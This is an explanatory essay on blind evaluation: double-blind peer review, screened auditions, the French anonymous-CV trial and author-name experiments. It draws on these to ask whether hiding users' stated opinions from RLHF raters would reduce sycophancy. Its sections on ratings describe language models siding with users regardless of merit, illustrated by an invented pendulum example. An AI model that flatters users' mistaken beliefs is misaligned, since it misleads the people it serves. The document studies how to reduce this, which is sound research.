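# Blind peer review and screened auditions as evidence for blinding AI raters

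## What is hidden in blind evaluation, and what AI raters see

In blind evaluation, the organisers deliberately withhold some fact about a work's maker or setting from the people judging it. Scientific journals and conferences do this when they send reviewers papers without the authors' names, and orchestras do it when they put a screen between an auditioning musician and the jury. The same idea has come up in the training of AI models, where people or other models rate a model's responses to users and can often see the user's own opinion.

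Researchers who submit a paper to a machine-learning conference usually have to remove their names from it first. NeurIPS (2026), a large annual conference in the field, tells authors to leave out the acknowledgments and to cite their own earlier work in the third person. The anonymity rule also covers code and linked pages, and the organisers reject papers that break it. The organisers still know the names, because authors enter them in the submission system, which uses them to avoid assigning a paper to reviewers who have recently shared an employer or a publication with one of its authors.

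Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, described how major American orchestras hold blind auditions. Each candidate gets a number and plays set excerpts for five or ten minutes behind a heavy cloth that lets sound through, and the jury writes its ratings next to the number. Some orchestras roll out a carpet because footsteps can reveal the player's sex. Where there is no carpet, the personnel manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes, and then make the footsteps himself. Only this manager can match numbers to names, and the jury does not learn the names until the last blind round is over. The jury often learned them before the audition ended, because almost all preliminary rounds used a screen when Goldin and Rouse wrote, but few final rounds did. They concluded that the screen helped women advance and win jobs, but others have since disputed this.

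In the two common forms of peer review, authors do not know who the reviewers are. Reviewers see the authors' names in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. The editor who makes the decision sees everyone's name in both. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American national standard for publishers, adds a triple form in which the editor does not see the names either. It also replaces "blind" with "anonymized" out of concern that "blind" is ableist, though NeurIPS still writes "double-blind".

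### Bias, noise and what agreement can show

Bias here means a consistent shift of judgements away from the right answer. Noise is disagreement between judges who look at the same work. Kahneman says in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that the mean squared error of a set of judgements equals the bias squared plus the noise squared.

Suppose a paper deserves 6 points out of 10, and three reviewers who see a famous name on it give 7, 8 and 9. Their average is 8, so the bias is 2 points and its square is 4. The scores have a variance of about 0.67, which is the noise squared. The three squared errors are 1, 4 and 9, and their average is 4.67, the sum of the squared bias and the squared noise. If the name is removed and each reviewer's score drops by two points, to 5, 6 and 7, the average squared error falls from 4.67 to 0.67, while the reviewers disagree as much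 as before. The two points were prestige bias, which means judging the same work more favourably because its author or institution is famous.

The example also shows the difference between reliability, which is how much independent judges of the same work agree, and validity, which is how well their judgements track the quality they should be measuring. Removing the name improved validity but did not change reliability.

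This is a problem for anyone who wants to check a panel by measuring its agreement. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, list rater bias among the systematic influences that threaten validity, and note that the usual estimates of reliability rarely include such influences. For scores from statistical models of test performance, they point out that if an analyst includes variation due to bias in the calculation, it counts as true difference between test takers and raises the reliability estimate. Similarly, reviewers who favor the same few universities should agree with each other more because of that shared bias.

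Noise is easier to measure than bias because nobody needs to know the correct answer. Kahneman described to Nesterak a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same case to many of its staff and measures how much their answers vary. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the audit found a difference closer to 55 percent. Finding a bias requires either a known right answer or an experiment that changes only the suspect fact.

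Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, hold that nobody can establish from a single decision that a human judge was biased. Kahneman thinks people can recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman. Christian and Mazor seem to be right, since an observer can't make the employer forget the candidate's sex and decide again. With a language model, an observer can submit the same text twice with one detail changed, so experiments on model raters can be much cleaner than experiments on people.

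### From a rater's choice to an updated model

Feedback training means training a model on ratings of its responses. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

1. A language model that can already follow instructions receives a prompt, which is whatever the user wrote.
2. The model produces two responses to it.
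3. A rater compares the two and chooses one. The rater may be a person or another language model (a "model rater").
4. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward.
5. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

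The rater's choice in step 3 can be finer than A or B. Some interfaces offer five grades, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and some offer eight, which rules out ties. Even with eight grades, developers have usually reduced the answer to which response won. Lambert points out that the winner only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

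Step 4 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(reward of A - reward of B))
```

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1. Since e to the power of minus 1 is about 0.37, the predicted probability that a rater will choose A is 1 / 1.37, or about 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts.

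Training reverses this calculation, because the developers know the raters' choices and need to find the rewards. For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is about 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. Over many comparisons, the penalty is smallest when the predicted shares match the real ones. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the fitted gap between the rewards therefore settles near 1, and if they split evenly, it settles at 0.

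This procedure doesn't take into account why the raters chose as they did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the reward represents whatever aspects of the response the rater is using. If careless errors are equally likely to affect A and B, they bring the shares closer to an even split but don't change which response comes out ahead. A consistent preference for something irrelevant remains however many comparisons the developers buy. The reward model learns that preference, and step 5 then trains the language model to satisfy it.

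Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while data from model raters is low in noise and high in bias. Model raters are still hard to avoid, because one human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. The claim that human data is low in bias needs some care, because Lambert also lists problems in preference data, including a preference for long answers and certain formatting, and traces some of these problems to the human raters. It is also unclear how much of the disagreement between human raters is error, since two people can reasonably want different things from a response. Lambert leaves open whether to treat their disagreement as noise or as information.

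### What the rater sees besides the response

A rater has to see the response and normally some version of the prompt. Other information tends to come along with these:

- The user's stated opinion. People often say what they think in the course of asking a question.
- The user's identity, such as a name, age, job or nationality, or simply which party in a quarrel the user is.
- A source label, meaning a statement about who or what wrote the response. Developers can easily leave this out. In Constitutional AI, an early method from the AI company Anthropic that uses model raters, the rater sees two responses marked only (A) and (B).
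- The order of the responses. One of them has to come first, so nobody can hide this, but researchers can show each pair both ways round and average the results.

Length and formatting are not on the list because they are part of the response itself, so raters still see them when facts about the response's origin or its reader are withheld.

Chat applications sometimes show a user two responses and ask which is better. The user is then also the rater, so the user's opinion can't be hidden from the rater. Lambert reports a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the responses. Using two people is harder in long conversations, because someone has to choose a response before the next message can follow.

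Schulman's question is about sycophancy, which means siding with the user, or with the user's stated view, regardless of merit. Christian and Mazor measured this kind of bias in both language models they tested. In an invented example of how ratings could introduce it, a user writes that they have always believed a heavy pendulum swings faster than a light one, and asks whether the weight of the bob changes the time of a swing. Response A explains that it doesn't, and that for small swings the time depends on the pendulum's length and on gravity. Response B praises the user's instinct and agrees that heavy bobs go a little faster.

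Suppose 73 raters in 100 choose A, the correct answer, when they see only the question and the two answers. When they can also see what the user believes, some of them waver, even if none intends to flatter the user. They may take the belief as a hint about the physics or feel that B is kinder. If the share choosing A drops to 50, the gap in reward drops from 1 to 0, and the reward model scores the correct answer and the agreeable one equally. If it drops to 27, the gap becomes minus 1 and training pushes the language model toward B.

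The obvious remedy is to delete the sentence about what the user has always believed from the prompt before the rater reads it. This is less like taking the author's name off a paper than it seems, because blind peer review and screened auditions hide who made the work. Of the items on the list, only the source label describes the maker, while the user's opinion and identity describe the person the work is for. The closest equivalent in an orchestra would be an audition jury that did not know what its audience likes to hear, and it would be strange to want that.

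A user's circumstances can affect how good an AI's answer is, unlike an author's fame, which has no bearing on the quality of a proof. A rater who doesn't know that the user is ten years old can't tell whether an explanation is at the right level. Christian and Mazor allow that fairness sometimes depends on knowing a fact rather than being blind to it. A rater may also need to see the user's opinion, because the user may want it checked.

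Even if the user's opinion is hidden from the rater, the model has read it and may reveal it in the response, as B does with its compliment. Christian and Mazor could avoid much of this problem because they designed their prompts for the purpose. Each prompt contained both parties' full accounts of a dispute, under the headings "my side" and "their side". To hide which party was the user, they changed only the headings, to "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side" (the letters were random). Few real prompts let the user's position be hidden so easily. If reviewers judge more fairly without an author's name, that is some reason to expect raters to judge better without a user's opinion, but only to the extent that the name and the opinion sway judges in similar ways and the rater needs the opinion no more than the reviewer needs the name.

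## When hiding information should improve a judgement

Knowing an author's university can bias a reviewer, but it can also be useful evidence about the paper. If one university's papers are better on average, hiding its name removes that evidence along with any prejudice. *No Peeking*, a paper on blinding in peer review, notes that discussions of the practice lack an account of when, how much and why to blind. Economists have worked out part of one, mostly by studying employers.

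### Dislike and inference

An employer may turn down a good candidate out of dislike for the candidate's group. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. In Gary Becker's classic version, the employer acts as if hiring someone from the disliked group added a fixed cost to the wage (described in Droege 2019, *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts*).

Statistical discrimination doesn't require any dislike of the group being discriminated against. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, define it as using a characteristic the decision-maker can see as a proxy for a relevant one they can't. In one of their examples, an employer believes from past experience that young women are more likely than men to leave. The employer can't tell which women will leave, so is reluctant to train any of them, including those who would have stayed.

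Hiding a candidate's group stops an employer from discriminating either out of dislike or by inference from group averages. If the employer was acting only on dislike, it loses no useful information. If it was drawing a correct inference from the averages, its estimates become less accurate, although good candidates from the group with the lower average benefit.

The employer's beliefs about group averages may also be wrong. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, doubted that such mistakes explain much discrimination, because an employer who keeps misjudging a group will overpay some workers and lose out to competitors who judge better. They also pointed out that a persistent mistake has the same effect in the analysis as a dislike of the group. Their argument about competition seems much weaker for peer review, because a reviewer who overrates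 a famous university loses no money.

### How much bias justifies hiding a fact

Suppose the papers submitted to a conference have an average quality of 5 points. University averages have a variance of 0.25, so a typical university's average is about half a point above or below 5. Within each university, paper quality has a variance of 1. A reviewer's impression of a paper equals its true quality plus a random error, which also has a variance of 1.

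Fang and Moro give the formula for the best estimate in this situation, which goes back to the economist Edmund Phelps:

```
estimate = w × impression + (1 - w) × group average
w = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)
```

For a reviewer who knows the university, w is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half. Aigner and Cain note that w is the reliability of the score in the test-theory sense. The less reliable the impression, the more weight the reviewer should give to the group average. If two papers both leave an impression of 7, but one comes from a university with an average of 5.5 and the other from a university with an average of 4.5, the informed reviewer should estimate 6.25 for the first and 5.75 for the second. This is statistical discrimination, and it is accurate, because among papers that leave an impression of 7, those from the stronger university average half a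 point more.

A blind reviewer can start only from the conference average of 5. The total variance across papers is now 1.25, so w is 1.25 / 2.25, or about 0.556, and both papers get 6.11.

The mean squared error of the best estimate is the variance of quality times the variance of error, divided by their sum. It is 0.5 for the informed reviewer and 1.25 / 2.25, or about 0.556, for the blind one, so knowing the university helps if the name doesn't bias the reviewer. If the name also shifts the informed reviewer's estimates by b points, up for favourites or down for the rest, the mean squared error rises to 0.5 + b². Hiding the name therefore helps only if b is more than about 0.24 points, because b² is then larger than the 0.056 gap between the two reviewers.

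If all universities had the same average, the name would carry no information. Both reviewers would then start from an error of 0.5, so hiding the name would help whenever there was any bias.

A bias of 0.24 can arise with little or no prejudice. The informed reviewer gives the university's average a weight of one half, so someone who thinks that average is 6.5 when it is 5.5 overrates every paper from there by half a point. If the reviewer is that far off about every university, the mean squared error is 0.75, far worse than the blind reviewer's. The two reviewers do equally well when the informed one is off by about 0.47 points in the university average, which is nearly as large as the real differences between universities. A reviewer with only a vague idea of which universities are good could still gain a little from seeing the name, but one who relies mostly on reputation might well not.

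The answer also depends on how much the reviewer learns from the paper itself. With everything else unchanged, the figures are:

| Variance of the error in the impression | Mean squared error, informed and unbiased | Mean squared error, blind | Bias above which hiding helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.952 | 0.39 |

Someone who reads a full paper carefully learns little more from the author's name, so hiding the name is worthwhile even if it causes only a slight bias. The name is more useful to someone skimming an abstract.

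*Blinded versus unblinded review*, a field study, reports that scores predicted later publication about equally well whether or not reviewers could see the authors' names. This suggests that the names added little useful information.

A conference might also care about treating equally good papers equally, as well as about mean squared error. Suppose two papers, one from each of the universities described earlier, both have a true quality of 7. On average, the unbiased informed reviewer will give them 6.25 and 5.75, while the blind reviewer will give both 6.11. The more accurate reviewer therefore gives good work a lower score when it comes from the weaker university, even without prejudice. An organiser could reasonably accept a mean squared error of 0.556 instead of 0.5 to avoid that.

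### What hiding does to effort

The calculation treats the quality of each paper as fixed, but authors decide how hard to work on their papers, and what the reviewer can see affects that decision. In the example, the blind reviewer relies more on the paper, so improving it by one point raises the blind reviewer's estimate by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.5 for the informed reviewer. Blind review therefore gives the author slightly more reason to improve the paper.

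This effect can create group differences where none existed. Fang and Moro describe a model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers choose how much to invest in their skills. The groups start out equal, but employers find it harder to judge the abilities of one group, so they give less weight to each member's evidence of skill. Members of that group therefore gain less from improving their skills, so they invest less and end up with lower average wages.

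*Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) focuses on incentives. In its model, an agent, such as an author, works on a project, and an evaluator gets a subjective and imperfect signal of the project's quality before accepting or rejecting it. The evaluator chooses in advance between informed review, where the agent's ability is visible, and blind review, where it isn't, but can't promise to apply a particular standard.

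That missing promise causes the trouble. An editor might like to announce a high standard for stars to get the most work out of them. But once a star's paper arrives, the work is done, and the editor only wants to know whether the paper is good. The star's record is evidence that it is, so the editor will accept it on a weaker impression than an unknown author's paper would need, and authors can foresee this.

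Taylor and Yildirim's main result is that informed review makes the standard too lenient for high-ability agents and too strict for low-ability ones, compared with the standard that best balances encouraging effort and choosing good projects. A well-known author who expects to be accepted anyway has less reason to improve the paper, and so does an unknown author who expects to be rejected anyway. Blind review holds everyone to the same standard, which often gives better incentives, but the evaluator loses information that would help pick the best projects.

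The evaluator does better with informed review under any of these conditions, other things being equal:

- Most of the agents have low ability. Droege explains that choosing the good projects then matters more than encouraging effort.
- The agent gains little from acceptance.
- The signal of quality is imprecise, so that knowing the agent's ability adds a lot.

The opposite conditions favour blind review. The point about precision agrees with the table above, although Taylor and Yildirim's model assumes an unbiased evaluator. In their model, blind review can be worth choosing even without bias to correct, which is not the usual argument for it.

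Droege added bias in her model of an audition, where the evaluator values a musician's ability and performance but subtracts a fixed amount for hiring a woman (taste-based discrimination). Above a certain level of bias, the evaluator prefers a blind audition out of self-interest, because able musicians then prepare hard and less able ones stay away. The screen benefits highly able women at that level of bias, and women of low ability when the bias is low. The result depends on performance being a good guide to preparation. If luck plays too large a part, the blind audition no longer draws effort only from able players, and even a very biased evaluator may do better knowing who is playing.

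These results come from models that assume evaluators and candidates calculate in this way, and it is hard to say how many do. A musician who has practised an excerpt for months probably wasn't working out the jury's acceptance threshold. But the general point, that candidates gain less by tailoring their work to a fact the judge can't see, requires less calculation.

Some field evidence supports a related effect from hiding the judge's identity instead. VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022) reports an experiment with state employees in China, whose supervisors rated their work. An employee who knows which supervisor will rate them can spend time pleasing that person. Not knowing who would rate them discouraged this and significantly improved the employees' performance.

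### The French trial of anonymous CVs

In 2006 France passed a law requiring firms with more than fifty employees to use anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the regulations to enforce it. In 2009 the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, started a voluntary version, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*. They found that the policy had hurt minority candidates, whom they had expected it to protect.

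J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies, describes how Pôle Emploi invited firms to take part if they had more than fifty employees and had asked it to screen applicants for a job lasting over three months. Of these, 62 percent agreed, for a total of 1,005 firms. For each job, an agent picked a pool of suitable CVs before the firm was randomly assigned to receive them with or without the personal details. The anonymous versions left out the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. The researchers tracked which of 1,268 candidates were interviewed and which were hired.

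Candidates counted as minority if they were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. They were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview with ordinary CVs, and 13 points less likely with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points. According to The Connexion's news report *Anonymous CVs don't work*, minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chance rose from one in 8 to one in 6. Firms held about as many interviews as before.

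Behaghel and colleagues offer two compatible explanations. The first is that the firms had chosen to take part. With ordinary CVs, firms that volunteered were more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than firms that declined, so the trial mostly hid names from recruiters who had been using them in minority candidates' favour.

The other concerns how recruiters read the rest of the CV. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* explains that minority candidates more often had gaps in employment, and that firms well disposed towards these candidates seemed to overlook such gaps. A gap caused by discrimination reveals little about how well someone works, but a recruiter who couldn't see the name and address had no reason to make allowance for it. The Connexion reports that the researchers also suggested recruiters may forgive mistakes in French when they see a foreign name.

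In the French trial, the hidden fact affected what the visible facts meant. The worked example doesn't include this effect, because the reviewer adds together the university and the impression as separate pieces of evidence. In one version of Phelps's model, though, the same score is a better guide to ability in one group than in another. An informed judge should then weight the score differently for each group, but a judge who can't see the group has to use one weight for everybody.

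It is less clear that the firms' judgements got worse, because the trial measured who got interviews and jobs, not how well they worked afterwards. If the recruiters had been interpreting the gaps correctly, hiding the details made their judgements less accurate. But they may have wanted to favour minority candidates regardless, in which case accuracy might not have fallen. According to The Connexion, hiding the details also weakened the tendency of men to recruit men, women to recruit women and young people to recruit the young, which was part of what its supporters had hoped for.

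In 2015 the government dropped the policy, partly because of these results. The trial could not fully justify this decision, because the law would also have covered the 38 percent of invited firms that declined to take part. Those firms were already less likely to hire minority candidates, and hiding names from them might have had the opposite effect. J-PAL makes the same point and calls for more research on compulsory schemes.

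### Where a user's opinion fits

Economists distinguish two motives in employers, taste and inference, and either can lead a rater of AI responses to side with the user. The rater may simply prefer the agreeable answer because it feels kinder, which is a taste. A rater who instead treats the user's belief as a hint about the facts is making an inference, and its reliability depends on how often such users are right.

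Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. A rater is 75% sure of A, and then learns that the user believes B. If the rater's mistakes and the user's are unrelated, the right response depends on the user's record:

- If users who volunteer an opinion on such questions are right half the time, the opinion carries no information and the rater should stay at 75%.
- If they are right 60% of the time, the rater should drop to about 67%.
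- If the question involves a popular misconception and they are right only 30% of the time, the rater should rise to about 88%, because the user's belief in B is now evidence for A.

The pendulum question from the previous section probably belongs with the misconceptions. Either way, a rater who can look up the physics already has a very precise signal, like the careful reader in the table. On questions like this, the user's opinion gives almost no evidence about which answer is true, so hiding it should make the verdict on the facts more accurate even if raters lean only slightly towards the user. Users do know things that raters can't look up, such as what error message appeared on their screen. But these are reports, not opinions, and developers could leave them in the prompt when they remove an opinion.

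The user's opinion is much more useful for judging what the user needs. Suppose a response to the pendulum question spends a paragraph explaining why people expect heavy bobs to swing faster and why they're wrong. That paragraph may be the most useful part for a user who has always believed this. A rater who can't see the user's belief may mistake the paragraph for padding and choose a shorter answer, much as the French recruiters took an employment gap at face value once they couldn't see who the applicant was.

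Hiding the user's view from raters also weakens a good incentive along with a bad one. The model gains less by agreeing with the user, which is the purpose of hiding the view, but it also gains less by finding and explaining the user's particular mistake. That loss may be acceptable on a factual question. It wouldn't be if a user had decided to leave their job and asked for help with the resignation letter, because a rater who didn't know about the decision might well prefer a response that listed the pros and cons of staying.

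## Randomised experiments that hide authors from peer reviewers

In the previous section's worked example, hiding a university's name became worthwhile once the name shifted a reviewer's estimates by about a quarter of a point. To apply that threshold, we need to know how far names shift real reviewers' estimates, and the most direct way to find out is to randomly assign which reviewers see the names. Such trials are rare. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains that journals typically don't let authors submit the same paper to two places at once, which makes it hard to have one paper reviewed both with and without names, and that publication matters too much to authors for editors to experiment freely. Most trials therefore cover a single journal or conference, and some have conflicting results.

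The economist Rebecca Blank reported an early trial in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (1991). Over two years from 1987, the American Economic Review randomly assigned 1,498 papers to reviewers who could see the authors' names or to reviewers who could not. According to Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, authors from the top and bottom institutions fared about the same either way. Authors from middling institutions, foreign authors and those outside academia did better when reviewers could see their names.

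*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) gives acceptance rates from Blank's tables, which show a small overall effect. With names visible, the journal accepted 23.5% of papers from the top 20 institutions and 9.9% of the rest. With names hidden, it accepted 19.1% and 7.6%, so the gap shrank by about two points. The largest change was among institutions just below the very best, whose acceptance rate fell from 20.9% to 13.4%. If half of that group's 274 papers were in each condition, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 1, so chance could explain it.

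In Blank's experiment, each paper went through only one kind of review. This weakens the design because every comparison is between different papers, and averaging out their differences in quality takes many papers.

### Sending everyone the same paper

The alternative is to keep the paper the same and change the names on it. In 1982, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers by authors at prestigious institutions to the same journals, under invented names and obscure affiliations. Editors or reviewers recognised three. Reviewers assessed the other nine, and the journals rejected eight of those. Prestige bias could explain the rejections, but nobody resubmitted the papers under their original names, and journals that reject most submissions might have turned down many of them anyway.

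For *Single-blind vs Double-blind Peer Review in the Setting of Author Prestige* (2016), Okike and colleagues fabricated a paper about training to improve communication in the operating room and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Working with an orthopaedics journal, they sent it to 256 reviewers, some of whom could see the names, and 119 completed a review. Among those who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't. With about 60 reviews in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 4 to 34 percentage points.

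Eminent names helped, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. No reviewer saw the paper under an obscure name, so the trial can't show whether identifying unknown authors hurts them.

### A Nobel laureate and his co-author

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) filled that gap with a real paper. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. Because both had written the paper, the editor of the Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance could truthfully show either one as the corresponding author. Nobody had posted or presented the paper, so reviewers couldn't look it up.

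The researchers invited more than 3,300 people to review it under five conditions. That figure comes from the same team's conference abstract, *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers’ Willingness to Review*.

| Name in the invitation | Name on the manuscript | Researchers invited | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 576 | 110 |
| None | Smith | 696 | 102 |
| None | Inoua | 739 | 101 |
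| Smith | Smith | 507 | 107 |
| Inoua | Inoua | 781 | 114 |

They randomised institutions, so that colleagues down the corridor from each other would not receive different versions and compare notes.

The experiment has five conditions because it asks two questions. One is whether an author's name affects who agrees to review. Among researchers who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The laureate's advantage is statistically significant, but the difference between Inoua and no name could easily be due to chance.

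The experiment also tested whether the name affects the verdict. Smith's admirers might be more likely to accept an invitation that names him, and their praise would be poor evidence of how the name affects a given reviewer. The main comparison therefore uses only the three conditions with an anonymous invitation, in which reviewers agreed to review before they saw any name. Of those who then saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. By a simple calculation, the 95% intervals for these differences are wide but exclude zero. Compared with no name, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by between 13 and 38 percentage points, and Inoua's raised it by between 4 and 30. Only 2 of 110 reviewers recommended outright acceptance when they saw no name, compared with 21 of 102 who saw Smith's.

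Huber and colleagues think that reviewers consciously or unconsciously credited Smith with better work because he was famous. They doubt that reviewers were doing him a favour, because few can have known him and the reports were anonymous. The reviewers may still have been making a reasonable inference from his reputation, but their answers to six standard questions about the paper make that harder to believe. Smith's name raised the ratings on all six, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which reviewers should have been able to judge by looking at them.

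The 65% needs some care because it comes from an arrangement that hardly exists in practice, where the invitation hides the author's name and the manuscript then reveals it. In ordinary single-blind review, the invitation would usually name the author. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were milder than those who learned the name later, perhaps because harsher reviewers had declined. With this self-selection included, the version naming Inoua still did worse than the anonymous one, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained.

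A bigger limitation is that the trial used only one manuscript. Its hundreds of reports give a fairly precise estimate of how finance researchers react to this paper under these names, but not of how they would react to other papers. Reviewers who saw no author name were split almost evenly on whether to reject it, so a name could easily change the outcome. A name might matter much less for a brilliant or hopeless paper. A Nobel laureate is also far more famous than the typical well-known author, so the effect of an ordinary good reputation is probably smaller. Since nobody knows what the paper deserved, the trial can't show whether reviewers who saw Smith's name judged it more accurately than those who saw no name. Reviewers also knew that their reports would be part of some study, though not which one.

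### The WSDM trial and the problem of false alarms

We can learn more about ordinary reputations from a trial across many papers. Tomkins and colleagues ran one at WSDM 2017, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the programme committee in half and let only one half see authors' names and affiliations in the submission system. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each half, although 47 ended up with only three reviews. The experiment stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it covers their recommendations but not the conference's decisions.

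The researchers then tried to predict whether a reviewer who could see the names would recommend acceptance. They used the paper's quality, measured by the scores of its two blind reviewers, along with facts about the authors. An effect of the authors' fame over and above that quality score would count as bias. They reported the results as odds multipliers:

| The paper has an author who is | Odds of a positive review multiplied by | 95% interval |
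|---|---|---|
| At Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |
| Famous (100 or more papers, at least 3 of them at earlier WSDM conferences) | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| At a top 50 university for computer science | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |

Under the model, a paper of average quality with none of the listed advantages has about a 14% chance of a positive review. The same paper would have about a 20% chance if it came from a top university and 25% if it came from one of the four companies. Average scores hardly differed between the two halves of the committee, so seeing names mostly changed which papers reviewers liked.

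The names had already made a difference before reviewing began, when WSDM reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who could see names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who couldn't. Their bids also leaned slightly towards papers from top universities and companies. This complicates the main result, as Tomkins and colleagues acknowledged, because a reviewer who bid for a paper out of admiration for its author's earlier work isn't a random member of the committee.

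Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, raised the more serious objection that the statistical test could find bias where there was none. This could happen because two blind reviewers give only a noisy estimate of a paper's quality, and papers from top universities may well be better on average.

The universities from the previous section show how this goes wrong. Paper quality averages 5.5 at one and 4.5 at the other, with a variance of 1 within each university, and a single reviewer's errors also have a variance of 1. Suppose one paper from each university gets an average of 7 from two blind reviewers. Averaging two reviews halves the error variance to 0.5, so the best estimate of a paper's quality gives its score a weight of two thirds and its university's average a weight of one third. The estimate is 6.5 for the paper from the stronger university and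 about 6.17 for the other. Reviewers who can see the names but ignore them will still tend to prefer the first paper, because it probably is better. But the two papers have the same quality score, so someone relying on the test would wrongly attribute the difference in reviews to the university's name.

Stelmakh and colleagues simulated this with no bias at all. A test that should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time could do so half the time or more, and having more papers made it worse. Their simulated reviewers agreed with each other much more than the real ones at WSDM, where the correlation between two blind reviewers was only about 0.38. They found further problems if the model is wrong about how quality affects recommendations, if scores from the same reviewer share that reviewer's quirks, or if reviewers see names while bidding on papers. They proposed a test that compares the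 blind and non-blind reviews directly, without using one set to estimate the papers' quality.

They didn't set out to prove or disprove the biases that Tomkins and colleagues reported, and the objection doesn't show that those biases are absent. But it is strongest for traits that correlate with quality, which plausibly include all three in the table. On its own, the WSDM trial is therefore weaker evidence of prestige bias than its intervals suggest. The objection doesn't apply to the two trials that sent everyone the same paper, because the paper's quality can't differ between conditions.

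### A neuroscience conference, with quality checked five years later

Uchida's trial avoids most of these problems while still covering many papers. In late 2019, Uchida randomly assigned 245 reviewers at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, to see authors' names or not. Each of 657 submissions was then randomly assigned to two reviewers from each group within its subfield, so reviewers couldn't choose papers by famous authors. The analysis compares the two groups' scores for the same paper, so it doesn't have to estimate the paper's quality.

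Reviewers who saw names scored submissions from non-students 0.53 points higher than those from students, on a scale of 1 to 10. Among blind reviewers the gap was 0.18. The gap between applicants from the top 20 institutions and the rest was 0.79 when reviewers saw names and 0.54 when they did not. Neither reduction is statistically significant at the 5% level after adjustment for testing several traits at once (p = 0.07 for student status and 0.18 for institution), though both look sizeable.

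Hiding names narrowed the gap between students and non-students by lowering the non-students' average score from 6.26 to 5.92, while the students' average barely changed (5.73 with names and 5.74 without). This still helps students, because the conference accepts the highest scorers up to a fixed number. If it had used only the scores from reviewers who saw names, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to get in than comparable non-students. With only the blind scores, the difference would have been about 1 point. Hiding names would barely have changed the gap between institutions at the conference's actual acceptance rate of about 60%, but would have reduced it from 17 points to 7 at a rate of 30%.

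Five years later, Uchida counted citations and publications. Blind and non-blind scores predicted citations equally well, and blind scores were, if anything, slightly better at predicting publication in influential journals. Seeing authors' names did not measurably improve the predictions. This is surprising because Cosyne reviewers read only a two-page summary, and by the reasoning of the previous section, a name should be most useful as extra evidence when reviewers can't see the full paper.

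The test could still have missed a modest loss. Uchida rules out a loss of more than about five citations per paper selected under blind review. That is small compared with the wide spread in citations, but the average submission had only about 26, so a loss of up to a fifth of the average remains possible. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because well-known authors may attract them partly for being well known. If so, the comparison is biased in favour of the reviewers who saw names.

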